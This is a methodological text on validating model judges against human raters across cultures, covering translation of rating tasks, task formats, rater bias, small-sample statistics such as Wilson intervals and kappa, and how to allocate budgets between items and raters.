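Translating a model's reply can change what raters are judging, whereas translating the question affects how they report their judgement. A literal Korean version of "Good question!" can be grammatical but awkward, as Oh and colleagues note. If a team translates an English reply into Korean, raters may object to something the translator introduced. If it translates a Korean reply into English, the honorifics that made it polite or rude may disappear. Raters should therefore see each reply in the language the model wrote it in, with instructions in a language they read well.

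Even common scale labels can differ in strength between languages. Harzing and colleagues cite a study in which English speakers gave "good" a strength of 74 and "very good" 87, while the equivalent Japanese terms scored 91 and 101. A Japanese rater who chooses "good" may therefore mean something stronger than an English speaker's "very good". It is probably easier to match labels that describe an action, such as "I would send this unchanged", "I would change a few words" and "I would rewrite it".

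"Offensive" is hard to translate into German, which has *beleidigend* for something that insults a person and *anstößig* for something that violates decency. A crude joke that insults nobody could be *anstößig* without being *beleidigend*, so the choice of word affects the ratings. The team can avoid the problem by asking two narrower questions, such as whether the text insults someone and whether it would be unacceptable at work.

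In back-translation, one person translates the questions and another, who has not seen the original, translates them back. A language model can do both steps in seconds, but a close match with the original may be misleading. If a model renders "offensive" as the German *offensiv*, which usually means "attacking" or "aggressive", the back-translation will probably contain "offensive" again and hide the error.

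Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, used GPT-4o to translate prompts for ten cultures and had three people correct the translations. Harzing and colleagues used a more thorough method for their second survey. Bilingual students discussed every sentence with the translator, first deciding whether it sounded natural before comparing it with the English. These discussions took at least three hours per language and, for some, up to eight hours over several sessions.

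Using English for everyone avoids translation but can make countries look more alike than they are. In one study, Harzing found that people chose the middle of the scale more often, and the ends less often, on English questionnaires than on ones in their native language. People with better English also gave more extreme answers. Respondents may be less sure of their judgement in a foreign language, or they may adjust their answers to the culture they associate with English. *Does Language Influence Response Styles?* tested the second explanation in 14 countries.

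### Forms of the task

| Form | What raters can report | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Whether the reply is acceptable | Hides how bad it is, and raters may draw the line in different places |
| Scale | How acceptable it is | Open to extreme and midpoint responding |
| Choice between two replies | Which is better | Does not show whether either is good enough |
| Marked passage with a reason | What is wrong and why | Slow to write and to analyse |
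| Group discussion | Shared norms and reasons for disagreement | Expensive, and confident or senior people can sway others |

If both replies to Ms. Han are rude, a rater who must choose between them will still mark one as better. The team can add a "neither is acceptable" option, but raters may differ in how readily they use it. The number of comparisons also grows quickly, from ten pairs per prompt with five models to 45 with ten models.

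Harzing and colleagues tested a related form, in which people ranked the best three of seven solutions to a management problem. Ranking removes extreme, midpoint and acquiescent responding, because everyone must assign the same ranks. The country groupings from the rankings fitted earlier research better than those from ratings. But the ratings concerned work values instead of management problems, so some of the improvement may come from the different questions.

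*JuICE* had raters mark passages, and the study of AI-generated African stories added group discussions. People who have discussed an item no longer rate it independently, so a team should collect individual ratings before any discussion and keep them unchanged afterwards.

A yes-or-no question about acceptability, followed by a short severity scale, is a sensible default for most validations. The team can then ask raters to mark passages and give reasons on a random sample of items and on the items where the groups disagree most.

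### How the set-up can steer raters

Answer options that include reasons can misrepresent what raters think. In CuBEs, someone who thought an AI's reply was flattering, but not for the prewritten reason, had to accept that reason or choose an answer they disagreed with. If a language model writes the options, it may leave out local reasons it doesn't know about, and the raters' answers will then look closer to the model's view than they are. It is better to base the options on open answers from people in each country, and to include "another reason" with space to explain.

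Asking different questions about chosen and rejected replies can also suggest to annotators which ones are supposed to be wrong. Zhang and colleagues had annotators assess the cultural appropriateness of the replies chosen as correct and the factual accuracy of the rejected ones. Mixing the two kinds of reply and asking the same questions about both avoids this problem.

If raters see a model judge's verdict before giving their own, some will adopt it. Suppose 60% of raters would agree with the judge independently, and a quarter of the rest adopt its verdict when they see it first. Measured agreement rises to 70%, although the judge is no better. Raters should submit their answer first and see the verdict afterwards only if the team wants to study how it affects them.

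Designers must also choose whether to ask raters for their own view or for what their society thinks. For example, 30% of raters might find a joke offensive, while 80% say that most people in their country would. This can happen because tolerant raters know that others are stricter, or because they wrongly believe it. In *What Do Cross-National Comparisons of Personality Traits Tell Us?*, behavioural and demographic signs of conscientiousness correlated strongly with people's perceptions of national character, but not with countries' average self-ratings. People can therefore know something about their society that averages of self-ratings miss, but they may also repeat stereotypes. A team that wants both views should ask two separate questions and never combine the answers, because estimating a group's opinion is a different task from giving one's own.

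### A pilot before the main study

A pilot with 40 raters per group and 30 items, ranging from clearly rude to clearly polite, would be enough to reveal large faults but not small ones. If a step splits a group into two halves of 20 and about half the people agree with a statement, the margin of error for the difference between the halves on one item is about 31 percentage points. Analysing all 30 items together gives a more precise estimate, but the team should still hide the model's maker and its verdicts from raters in the main study, even if the pilot finds no effect.

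1. Ask five people per language to explain every question and answer option in their own words. Rewrite any that two of them misunderstand.
2. Give a random half of the bilingual raters the instructions and questions in English and the other half a version in their own language. The replies stay the same. A difference between the halves points to a language effect or a bad translation.
3. Mix three anchors in with the other items, without marking them. Replace them if the groups rank them differently.
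4. Ask a random half whether each email is polite and the other half whether it is rude. If the shares agreeing add up to well over 100% in one group, suspect acquiescence.
5. Count how often each rater uses the ends and the middle of the scale. *A Cross-National Comparison of Extreme Response Style Measures* compared five measures of extreme responding among 6,146 people in 36 countries, and simply counting the end points worked slightly better than the others.
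6. Tell a random half that the research team built the model, if this is true, and tell the others nothing about its maker. Higher ratings in the informed half suggest politeness towards the researchers.
7. Let a random half write their own reasons before anyone sees prepared options. If many of these reasons fit none of the options, rewrite the options.
8. Correct the faults and test the new version on different people, because the first raters already know the items.

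## How a small validation sample misleads

Good task design cannot make up for too few raters or items, and many validations have few of both. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found a median of two human evaluators per study, or three among the 36 studies that had any. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) says that researchers do not usually justify the size of their validation samples.

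### What recent studies of culture check

Studies of culture also rely on few raters, although they cover many countries. *SCOPEBENCH* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models know which norms apply everywhere and which apply in only one culture. *Can LLMs Express Personality Across Cultures?* (Dey, Khanter and colleagues, 2025) introduces CulturalPersonas, a dataset for testing whether models can express the personality traits typical of a country. The table compares the human checks in these two papers with those in three studies from earlier sections.

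| Study | Raters | Items checked | Countries in the benchmark | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *XL-SafetyBench* | 1 in each of 7 countries | 50 cultural scenarios per country | 10 | The judge agrees substantially with people |
| *The Culture Within* | 3 | 65 responses | 75 | The judges' scores are conservative |
| Vo and Koyejo | 3 | 400 responses | Up to 145 | The judge is a reliable proxy for people |
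| Liang and colleagues | 2, plus an adjudicator | 200 responses | 49 | The judge is reliable |
| Dey and colleagues | 2 students per country | 10 scenarios and 50 questions per country | 6 | The questions are coherent and fit the country |

The raters for *XL-SafetyBench* decided whether a model had noticed a taboo hidden in an ordinary request, such as using red ink for name tags in South Korea. For someone who knows the taboo, this is close to a question of fact, so a check by one rater per country gives some evidence that the judge can do this task in the seven countries checked. It cannot show whether the judge can do it in France, Indonesia or Türkiye, where nobody checked it, or how many South Koreans would mind the red ink.

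In *The Culture Within*, raters and judges were both shown a written norm and decided whether a response followed it. The check supports the claim that the judges can make this comparison, but it used only 65 responses for 75 countries, so at least ten countries had none. Vo and Koyejo checked 400 responses, which gives a fairly precise overall figure, but only 100 came from the benchmark with 145 countries, so at least 45 of those countries had none.

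Liang and colleagues gave models false statements about norms and had GPT-5.5 judge whether each response accepted the error, avoided the question or corrected it. GPT-5.5 received a description of the error, so much of its task was reading comprehension. The validation sample of 200 responses supports the claim that GPT-5.5 can usually tell when a model accepts a known error. But the sample has only about four responses per country, which is too few to show whether people in the 49 countries would consider the corrections accurate.

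Dey and colleagues had people from every country in their dataset. Two students who grew up in Brazil can point out a scenario that seems foreign to both, but cannot show whether older Brazilians would agree.

Adding items does not make up for missing groups of raters. *Judge's Verdict* used 1,994 items with three raters each, or 5,982 ratings, but all the raters came from a North American pool.

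### Ninety per cent of 50 items

Suppose a rater in South Korea and a model judge agree on 45 of 50 emails. The measured agreement is 90%, but another 50 emails would probably give a different figure. A 95% confidence interval shows how far off the measured figure could reasonably be. If a team repeated the study many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. For a percentage, the Wilson interval works well even in small samples:

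(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the measured agreement (0.9), n is the number of items (50) and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval runs from about 79% to 96%, so the judge might disagree with this rater on anywhere from one email in 25 to one in five.

Comparisons between countries are even less certain. If the judge matches one country's rater on 45 of 50 items and another's on 40 of 50, the gap is 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −4 to 24. The judge may be much worse in the second country, or slightly better.

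The interval for kappa is also wide. If a single country matched the whole cultural sample in *XL-SafetyBench*, with 87.6% agreement and a kappa of 0.75, the interval for kappa from its 50 items would be roughly 0.57 to 0.93. That range extends below the common minimum of 0.60 and above the stricter 0.80.

A sample can also be smaller than it looks. In *The Culture Within*, three raters each labelled 35 responses, but 20 of those were the same for all three, so the 105 labels cover only 65 responses. One judge matched 90 of the labels (85.7%) and the other matched 91 (86.7%), so they differ by a single label.

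The 1,238 pairs of scores in the Igbo study come from only 59 questions, which seven models answered in three language set-ups. If a judge is wrong about a custom, it may score all 21 answers about it wrongly. A standard approximation for the equivalent number of independent pairs is the total divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of answers per question and ρ is the correlation between the judge's errors on the same question. If ρ were 0.2, the 1,238 pairs would carry about as much information as 248 independent ones.

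Teams can also mislead themselves by using the same sample to improve a judge and to evaluate it. Suppose a team tries ten versions of the judge's prompt on the same 50 items, and each version has a true agreement rate of 85%. If their results varied independently, the best version would typically score about 92%. In practice the versions would make some of the same errors, so the exaggeration would be smaller. The team should still test the best version on new items. After finding that their judge confused length with coherence, Vo and Koyejo adjusted its scores, and the correlation with human ratings rose from 0.75 to 0.81. They do not mention checking the adjusted judge on new responses.

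### A good average can hide a failing group

Suppose a team checks a model judge in seven countries with 50 items each. The judge matches the human rater on 47 items in each of six countries and on 29 in the seventh. Pooled agreement is (6 × 47 + 29) / 350, or 89%. Agreement in the seventh country is only 58%, barely better than chance if there are two equally common labels. A reader who sees only the pooled figure would approve the judge for all seven countries.

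*XL-SafetyBench* has the same number of countries and cultural scenarios, and its published agreement of 87.6% is also a pooled figure, so it cannot rule out that the judge failed in one country. A partial breakdown is mildly reassuring. Kappa was 0.72 for South Korea, Japan, Spain, the United States and Germany together, and 0.75 once India and the United Arab Emirates were included. The judge therefore probably did at least as well in India and the Emirates as in the other five countries on average, although agreement could still have been much lower in one of those five.

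The researchers also tested how far the judge's errors could change their results. In 1,000 simulations, they flipped labels at random, at rates based on the observed disagreement, and the models' ranking hardly changed. Random errors largely cancel out over many responses, but errors in one direction do not, and the researchers say their simulations do not rule these out. For example, the ten main models noticed 38.5% of the taboos in the Turkish scenarios, compared with 69.5% in the American ones. If the judge missed a fifth of the Turkish responses in which a model noticed the taboo, the true Turkish figure would be about 48%, and almost a third of the gap would come from the judge.

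Pooling different types of item can hide a weakness in the same way. Vo and Koyejo found strong disagreement between judge and raters on 78 of their 400 responses, or 19.5%. About 30 of the 78 involved distinctions between subgroups of a country, mostly in scores for how well a response reflected the norms of a particular ethnic, religious or regional group. If all 30 were among the 100 responses scored on this, the judge and raters disagreed strongly on at least 30% of those responses, compared with at most 16% of the other 300. The judge would then be least reliable for the minorities that this benchmark was meant to cover.

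A team that breaks its results down by country should expect some variation by chance. If the true agreement were 89% in all seven countries, the lowest result would still typically be about 41 out of 50, or 82%. A result of 29 out of 50 is far too low to explain by chance.

### What three to five raters miss

With more items, a team can estimate more precisely how closely a judge agrees with the team's raters, but those raters are no more typical of their group. Suppose 60% of a group would object to an email. If the team picks three members at random, the chance that at most one objects is 0.4³ + 3 × 0.6 × 0.4², or 35%. The majority would then call the email acceptable, contrary to the group's view. The table gives the chance of this error for different numbers of raters.

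| Share of the group that objects | 1 rater | 3 raters | 5 raters | 25 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 35% | 32% | 15% |
| 70% | 30% | 22% | 16% | 2% |
| 90% | 10% | 3% | 1% | Under 0.1% |

Going from three raters to five barely helps when opinion is close to even. Two raters with an adjudicator give the same result as a majority of three, because the adjudicator decides only when the two disagree.

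These errors can make a bad judge look good or a good judge look bad. Suppose a judge passes a set of emails, each of which 60% of South Korean managers would object to. The judge would be wrong about every email, but if the majority vote of three raters were used to check it, it would appear right on about 35% of them.

Close splits can be common. In a quarter of the 990 conversations that Aroyo and colleagues studied, "safe" and "unsafe" each received between 15 and 25 of the 40 votes.

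If 25 of 40 raters called a conversation safe and 15 called it unsafe, three raters picked at random from the 40 would produce an "unsafe" majority 31% of the time, and five would do so 26% of the time. The risk approaches 50% as the split gets closer to even. Across roughly 250 such conversations, a study with five raters would probably reverse the majority label on 65 or more, and it could report those labels without any sign that the larger group was divided.

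The result also depends on where the few raters come from. In the same study, the average distance between two raters' answers was 0.018 for American men in the larger recruitment pool and 0.123 for Indian men in the smaller one. Three of the American men would probably have agreed, making the task look easy. The smaller pool had only 12 Indian raters in total, so the 0.123 is a rough estimate, and the overall difference between the two pools was not statistically significant.

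### No failures in 50 items

If a judge's true error rate is r, the chance that it makes no errors in 50 items is (1 − r)⁵⁰. That chance falls to 5% when r is about 5.8%, so a perfect result is still compatible with an error rate of nearly 6%. The rule of three gives a quick approximation of this rate by dividing three by the number of items. If a company's assistant sent 100,000 emails a month in South Korea, a failure rate of 6% would mean 6,000 bad emails.

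Zero errors are even less informative about a single topic. *XL-SafetyBench* divides its cultural scenarios into six categories, including funerals, food and forms of address, so 50 scenarios give about eight per category. If the judge made no errors on the eight funeral scenarios, its error rate for that category could still be as high as 31%. The paper acknowledges that even all 100 scenarios per country are too few for firm conclusions about single categories.

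People can also overlook rare problems that are in the sample. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tested this with benchmarks made of paired sentences, one of which should be more acceptable than the other. In one benchmark, about 5.5% of the pairs counted as faulty. When scored against the judgements of other people who had seen the same pairs, panels of three people achieved an F1 of only 0.33 at finding the faulty ones, and panels of five reached 0.37. An F1 of 1 would mean finding every faulty pair and flagging nothing else. Language models mostly did worse, with six of the seven automated checks scoring below a single person. The benchmark concerns grammar, but a team looking for rare offensive replies faces the same difficulty.

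### High agreement with the wrong statistic

Percentage agreement is also misleading when problems are rare. Suppose a human rater flags 5 of 100 replies as offensive. Judge A flags none, Judge B flags five other replies, and Judge C flags four of the human's five plus one the human didn't flag.

| | Agreement | Kappa | Offensive replies found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 95% | 0 | 0 of 5 |
| Judge B | 90% | −0.05 | 0 of 5 |
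| Judge C | 98% | 0.79 | 4 of 5 |

Judge B and the person agree on 90 of the 100 replies, all of which neither flagged. Two raters who each flagged 5% of replies at random would be expected to agree on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, of them, so kappa is slightly below zero. Judge A is just as useless, though it agrees with the person even more often.

Researchers sometimes report percentage agreement because kappa is low. When raters checked the quality of the items for *XL-SafetyBench*, both approved more than 90%, which pushed kappa towards zero. The paper treats this as a known artefact and reports agreement of 92.7% to 98.1% instead. But a low kappa can also reflect real disagreement about which items to reject. If each of two raters rejected 3 of 100 items and they never rejected the same one, agreement would be 94% and kappa −0.03. The simplest solution is to report how many items each rater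 rejected and how many both did. In *XL-SafetyBench*, the disagreement did limited harm because the researchers dropped any item that either rater rejected.

In Dey and colleagues' study, both student raters in some countries accepted every cultural norm on the list, so kappa was undefined. The norms may all have been good, or the students may have been reluctant to reject any. Adding a few deliberately false norms would have shown whether the students could spot a bad one.

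A common way to overstate agreement on graded scales is to count scores within one point of each other as a match. In the Igbo study by Uzor and colleagues, Gemini and the linguist scored the truth of the cultural content from 0 to 2. Their scores were within one point of each other for 87.5% of the responses, but identical for only 59.8%. Gemini's average score was 0.57, more than ten times the linguist's average of 0.05.

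On a three-point scale, two scores can differ by more than one point only if one is 0 and the other is 2. The remaining 12.5% are therefore explanations that one rater considered completely wrong and the other completely right. A judge that gave every response a 1 would be within one point 100% of the time. Exact agreement is also a weak measure here, because the linguist's average is so low that at least 94% of the linguist's scores must have been 0. A judge that always answered 0 would have matched the linguist far more often than Gemini did.

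Gemini's leniency also affected the scores of individual models. It gave GPT-OSS 120B's explanations an average of 1.11, while the linguist gave them 0.07. Someone who relied on Gemini would conclude that this model understood Igbo culture moderately well. A second linguist might have been less severe, but to close that gap they would have had to disagree with the first on a large share of the responses.

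### Items that were easy to collect

All the intervals above are valid only if the team drew its items at random from the kind of material the judge will later rate. Teams often use what is at hand instead, such as English prompts, examples from an earlier benchmark or replies that seem easy to judge. This convenience sampling can bias the result, and the intervals don't account for that bias.

Suppose 80% of an assistant's emails are routine, and the judge agrees with people on 95% of those. The other 20% are sensitive, such as condolences and refusals, and agreement on them is 55%. Overall agreement is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 55%, or 87%. A team that tests only routine emails would measure about 95%. With 1,000 of them, the 95% confidence interval would be about 93.5% to 96.2%, which excludes the true figure. Testing more routine emails would narrow the interval without moving it closer to 87%.

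Quality control can have the same effect. Liang and colleagues discarded 1,022 of their initial 4,345 norms because fewer than two of three reviewers confirmed the proposed label. The discarded norms often concerned hospitality, respect for family and religious rules about food, where a widely shared value takes a local form. Uzor and colleagues revised or removed questions on which native speakers did not agree. Excluding disputed items makes sense for a test that needs one correct answer, but users will still ask about the omitted topics. Agreement on the remaining items is probably higher than it would be on users' questions.

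A team that deliberately collects difficult items will have the opposite bias and underestimate how well the judge does in ordinary use. The best source of items is a random sample of real requests from the countries concerned, if users have agreed to this. A team that wants extra condolence emails can add them and then weight each type of request by its share of real use, as in the calculation above.

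### When a small sample is enough

A small sample can be enough to reject a bad judge. If a team requires 80% agreement and the judge matches people on 8 of 20 randomly chosen items, the 95% confidence interval for the true agreement rate is about 22% to 61%. The team can reject the judge without checking more items, unless it suspects that the instructions or the raters are at fault. Approving a good judge takes more evidence, because even if it matches people on 45 of 50 items, the true rate could be just below 80%.

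Few observations are also enough to detect a large, consistent difference. *XL-SafetyBench* compared how often ten models noticed a taboo when a user asked about it directly in a short question and when it was a minor detail in a longer request. The average fell from 83.2% to 49.9%, and all ten models did worse on the longer requests. If the form of the request made no difference, the chance of all ten changing in the same direction would be about 1 in 500. Ten models were therefore enough to show a drop, although its exact size still depends on the judge's accuracy.

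Questions of fact need fewer raters than questions of taste. If 98% of adults in a country know that a certain flower is for funerals, a majority of three randomly chosen adults will be wrong about it only 0.1% of the time. Two or three people can check such an item if they come from the right region and know the custom. The number of items still matters, because a model that judges flower customs accurately may be unreliable on forms of address.

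A small pilot is enough to find common faults. If a badly translated question confuses 30% of raters, a pilot with ten raters has a 97% chance of including at least one who is confused by it.

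## Choosing the number of items, groups and raters

With 4,000 ratings, a team could have five people rate each of 800 emails or a hundred people rate each of 40. To choose, it needs to know how much of the uncertainty in its result comes from the emails and how much from the people.

### The variance of a group's average

Suppose K raters from one group all rate the same N emails, giving 1 for "rude" and 0 for "acceptable". The group's average is then the share of answers that were "rude". As in the regression for D3CODE, each rating is the overall average β₀ plus v_j for the email, u_i for the rater's strictness and ε_ij for whatever remains. The average of all NK ratings is therefore

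β₀ + (mean of the N values of v_j) + (mean of the K values of u_i) + (mean of the NK values of ε_ij)

The mean of n independent values has 1/n of the variance of a single value, and the variances of independent terms add up. The variance of the group's average is therefore

σ²_item / N + σ²_rater / K + σ²_residual / (NK)

More emails do not shrink the middle term, because a strict rater is strict about all of them.

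For example, an item variance of 0.09, a rater variance of 0.04 and a residual variance of 0.12 add up to 0.25, the variance of a yes-or-no answer when opinion is evenly split. A rater variance of 0.04 means a standard deviation of 0.2, so a fairly strict rater might call 70% of the emails rude when the average rater calls 50% rude. The standard error in the table is the square root of the sum of the three parts.

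| Items | Raters | Ratings | Item part | Rater part | Residual part | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 0.00045 | 0.00800 | 0.00012 | 0.093 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 5,000 | 0.00009 | 0.00800 | 0.00002 | 0.090 |
| 200 | 20 | 4,000 | 0.00045 | 0.00200 | 0.00003 | 0.050 |
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 0.00180 | 0.00200 | 0.00012 | 0.063 |

With 200 emails and five raters, the 95% margin is about 18 percentage points either way. Adding 15 raters would nearly halve it, whereas adding 800 emails would hardly change it. The team could also reduce the margin without spending more by using 20 raters and 50 emails, which is still 1,000 ratings. For a fixed number of ratings, the margin is smallest when the ratio of raters to items equals the ratio of rater variance to item variance. Here, that means about 21 raters and 47 emails for 1,000 ratings.

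### Why repeated raters make results look too certain

A common mistake is to treat the 1,000 ratings from five people as if 1,000 people had given one each. The rater variance would then be divided by 1,000 instead of 5, and the formula would give 0.09/200 + (0.04 + 0.12)/1,000, or 0.00061. The standard error would appear to be 0.025 instead of 0.093, and the margin 5 points instead of 18.

Early simulations of how many raters a study needs made this simplification. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, fitted statistical distributions to seven sets of human ratings, including comments rated for toxicity and tweets rated for offensiveness. They used these distributions to generate ratings by imaginary people and two imaginary models. Model A answered exactly as the people did, and model B did so with some added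 distortion. They then varied N and K and checked how reliably a significance test found A to be better.

One of their metrics was the mean absolute error, the average difference between a model's mean rating of an item and the human raters' mean rating. On this metric, a study with 1,000 items needed at least 25 raters per item, or 25,000 ratings, to tell the models apart. Few test sets are that large. However, each simulated model rated an item as many times as there were raters, so part of the benefit of adding raters came from steadier model averages. The benefit would probably be smaller for a team whose model judge rates each item once.

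The simulation treated every rating as independent of the rater's other ratings. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) removed this assumption in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. They used the bootstrap, which imitates repeating a study by drawing new samples from the ratings it already has. An item or rater can appear more than once in a sample. They compared three ways of drawing the samples:

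1. **Items and raters.** Draw a set of items and a set of raters, and use each drawn rater's answers to all the drawn items. A strict rater stays strict throughout the sample. This requires data in which everyone rated everything, such as the smaller DICES set.
2. **Raters within each item.** Draw a set of items, then draw separately from the ratings of each one. Strict and lenient raters get mixed afresh for every item, so their habits largely average out.
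3. **Batches.** Draw whole batches of items that the same people rated, then draw items and raters within each batch. This suits the toxicity data, in which a few people rated 20 comments together.

They again compared a model that answered like the people with a worse one, made by randomly changing 30% of the answers. On DICES, with 5,000 ratings and accuracy against the majority label as the metric, the p-value was 0.045 when the sampling took into account who gave each rating and 0.019 when it did not. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two models were equally good.) On the toxicity data, 500 ratings seemed enough for a significant difference in accuracy when they ignored the batches, but they needed 2,500 when they took the batches into account. For other metrics, the required number of ratings only doubled.

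The gap was larger for models that were harder to tell apart. When the worse model had only 20% of its answers changed, 25,000 ratings were enough on DICES if the sampling did not account for which rater gave each rating, but even 50,000 were not enough if it did.

### When more items are better

Dorner and Hardt (2024) give a mathematical proof in *Don't Label Twice* that supports the opposite advice, to collect one rating each on as many items as possible. They consider a team that wants to find the more accurate of two classifiers, such as two model judges that label emails rude or acceptable. The correct label is the one most people in the population would give. If the budget is large enough, the team is most likely to pick the better judge by buying one label per email.

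Suppose each label has a 70% chance of matching the majority view. The expected measured difference between the judges is then their true difference multiplied by 2 × 0.7 − 1, or 0.4. Taking the majority vote of three people raises the chance of a match to 78.4% and the multiplier to 0.568, which is 42% higher. But the same budget then covers only a third as many emails, which increases the random error by 73% (a factor of √3) and more than cancels the gain.

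The theorem applies when there are two possible labels, each label is more likely to be right than wrong, and the team selects raters separately for each item. Having the same five people label the whole dataset does not meet the last condition. Dorner and Hardt list three exceptions: the labels' errors may favour the worse judge, voting may improve the labels mainly where this helps the better judge, or the items may be expensive. The first could easily happen in a study of culture. If all the available raters are English-speaking graduates, and one judge has learned mainly from such people, their single labels will favour that judge no matter how many emails they cover.

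Comparing judges against single labels can also reveal which judge is better without accurately measuring how good either one is. If labels are right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated to the judges', a judge with a true accuracy of 90% will match 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%, of them. A judge with a true accuracy of 80% will match 68%. The ranking is correct, but both figures are too far below the true accuracies to be used for deciding whether to approve either judge.

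Evidence from translation supports the same advice for ranking systems. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, had professional translators mark errors in the output of 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese systems. Three people rated every translation of each of 181 documents. The researchers drew subsets of these ratings to simulate many smaller studies, then checked whether significant differences between systems in one study had the same direction in another. Rating a given number of documents once each produced more stable rankings than rating half as many twice each.

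Having the same person rate every system's translation of a document helped even more. For English–German, this roughly doubled the stability of the ranking compared with assigning translations without restriction. A harsh rater lowers every system's score by a similar amount, so the harshness mostly cancels out in comparisons between systems. The study used experts, had at most three ratings per item and looked only at rankings.

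The same reasoning explains why comparisons between cultures need many raters. When two groups rate the same emails, the rudeness of the emails largely cancels out, but the strictness of individual raters doesn't, because nobody can rate as a member of both groups. When the same people rate two models, their strictness largely cancels out, so the team can spend its money on items.

### Majority labels, distributions and rankings

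*Forest vs Tree* (2025), an earlier simulation by Pandita, Korn and colleagues, compared different targets directly, using budgets of 100 to 50,000 ratings and 1 to 500 raters per item. The table shows the smallest budget at which the test reliably detected the better model, along with the number of raters per item that gave the clearest result.

| Target | Smaller DICES set | D3CODE | Toxicity |
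|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label (accuracy) | 1,000 ratings, K = 1 | 2,500 ratings, K = 2 | 2,500 ratings, K = 1 |
| Distribution of answers (total variation) | 500 ratings, K = 80 | 1,000 ratings, K = 140 | 1,000 ratings, K = 120 |

Total variation measures how far a model's distribution of answers is from the human raters' distribution. Using this measure took fewer ratings in total but far more raters per item.

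The design in the second row is unsuitable for a real study as it stands, because 500 ratings with 80 raters per item cover only about six conversations. Six were enough in the simulation because the same process produced every item and every error of the worse model. A real judge might handle routine emails well but fail on condolences, and a team would probably miss this with only six items.

The advice to use one or two raters per item for majority labels does not always hold. When Pandita and colleagues resampled real ratings in 2026, one rater per item was still best for accuracy on the toxicity data, but the best number was 40 on DICES and 100 on D3CODE. Both datasets are closer to a cultural validation than the toxicity data, because they concern offence or safety and have raters from varied backgrounds.

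For distributions, the number of raters needed also depends on what the team wants to know about them. In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, Kohli (2026) used 3,113 pairs of sentences. For each pair, 100 people had judged whether one sentence followed from the other, and Kohli trained models on the answers of 3 to 100 of them. Ten raters per pair gave 87–95% of the possible improvement in matching how opinion was split, but learning which pairs people disagreed about took 20 to 50 raters. These figures are for training a model on one language task, so they are only a rough guide for validation.

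| What the team wants to know | Where to spend the money |
|---|---|
| Which of two judges matches the majority more often | Many items with one or a few raters each, drawn afresh for each item |
| How several models rank | Many items, with the same person rating all the models' replies to a prompt |
| How opinion is split on each item | At least 10 raters per item in each group, and 20 to 50 to find the disputed items |
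| How a group's average differs from another's | Many different people in each group, with enough items to cover the topic |

If a team has several of these aims, the most demanding one sets the minimum number of raters and the minimum number of items.

### Precision for each group and for differences

Suppose a study has 200 emails and 160 raters, in eight groups of 20. With the variances above, the standard error is about 0.026 for the overall average but 0.050 for any one group. A team that calculated only the first figure would think its estimate for South Korean managers was almost twice as precise as it is.

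Differences between groups are less certain still, because both averages contain error. If every email is equally rude to both groups, apart from a constant difference in strictness, the item part cancels out and the variance of the difference is

2 × (0.04/20 + 0.12/4,000) = 0.00406

The standard error is 0.064. If the two groups' reactions to the emails were unrelated, none of the item part would cancel, and the standard error would be 0.070. The actual value is usually between these two.

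A study also needs adequate power, which is the chance of detecting a difference that exists. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the true difference must be about 2.8 times the standard error, or 18 percentage points in this example. If 50% of one group's answers were "rude", the other group's share would have to be about 68% or 32%. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many raters.

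The existing simulations do not compare groups of raters. Pandita and colleagues leave cultural and social subgroups to future work, so their numbers apply to a whole pool of raters and are too low for a study that compares groups within it.

Comparing groups of unequal size wastes raters. With N fixed, the precision of a difference depends mainly on 1/K_A + 1/K_B, where K_A and K_B are the sizes of the two groups. If 90 of 100 raters are American and 10 are Nigerian, the comparison is only as precise as one with 18 raters in each group. Adding another 900 Americans would make it as precise as one with just under 20 in each. It is better to hire more Nigerians, even at a higher price. If a rater costs four times as much in one group, the team gets the most precise comparison for its money by hiring half as many raters in that group as in the other.

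Small groups can also make the judge seem worse in one country than in another when the data show no difference. Suppose people in two countries call 12 percentage points more emails rude than the model judge does. This gap would be clearly significant with 80 raters in the first country, but not with 10 in the second. The team might then conclude that the judge is too lenient only in the first country, although the gap is identical. To claim that the judge does worse in one country, the team has to test the difference between the two gaps.

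Finally, the larger group dominates a pooled average unless the team weights each group by its share of the product's users.

### Estimating the variances in a pilot

The variances 0.09, 0.04 and 0.12 are only an example, and a team should estimate its own from a pilot in which everyone in a group rates the same items. This approach comes from generalizability theory, which psychologists developed for tests with several raters. Researchers first estimate how much of the variation comes from each source, then calculate the error that different study designs would have. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) applies the theory to studies in which models do the rating, and recommends starting with a small crossed pilot.

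*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on the same theory, separates relative error from absolute error. Relative error changes the order of the items, whereas absolute error also includes anything that raises or lowers all the scores. Strict raters may rank ten emails in the same order as lenient raters, so their strictness matters little for choosing the best email, but it matters a lot if the team rejects every email that more than 30% of people call rude.

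The pilot needs enough raters to estimate rater variance reliably. If 40 raters give an estimate of 0.04, the true value could plausibly be from about 0.027 to 0.066. At 0.066, the smallest detectable difference in the example would be 23 points instead of 18. With only five raters, the upper limit would exceed 0.25, the maximum total variance of a yes-or-no rating, so the estimate would be useless for planning.

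### A plan for eight groups

Suppose a company wants to compare how people in eight countries judge its assistant's emails. It draws 200 emails at random from real requests and wants 20 ratings per email from each country. That makes 8 × 20 × 200 = 32,000 ratings. At 1.5 minutes each, they take 800 hours, and at $15 an hour they cost $12,000.

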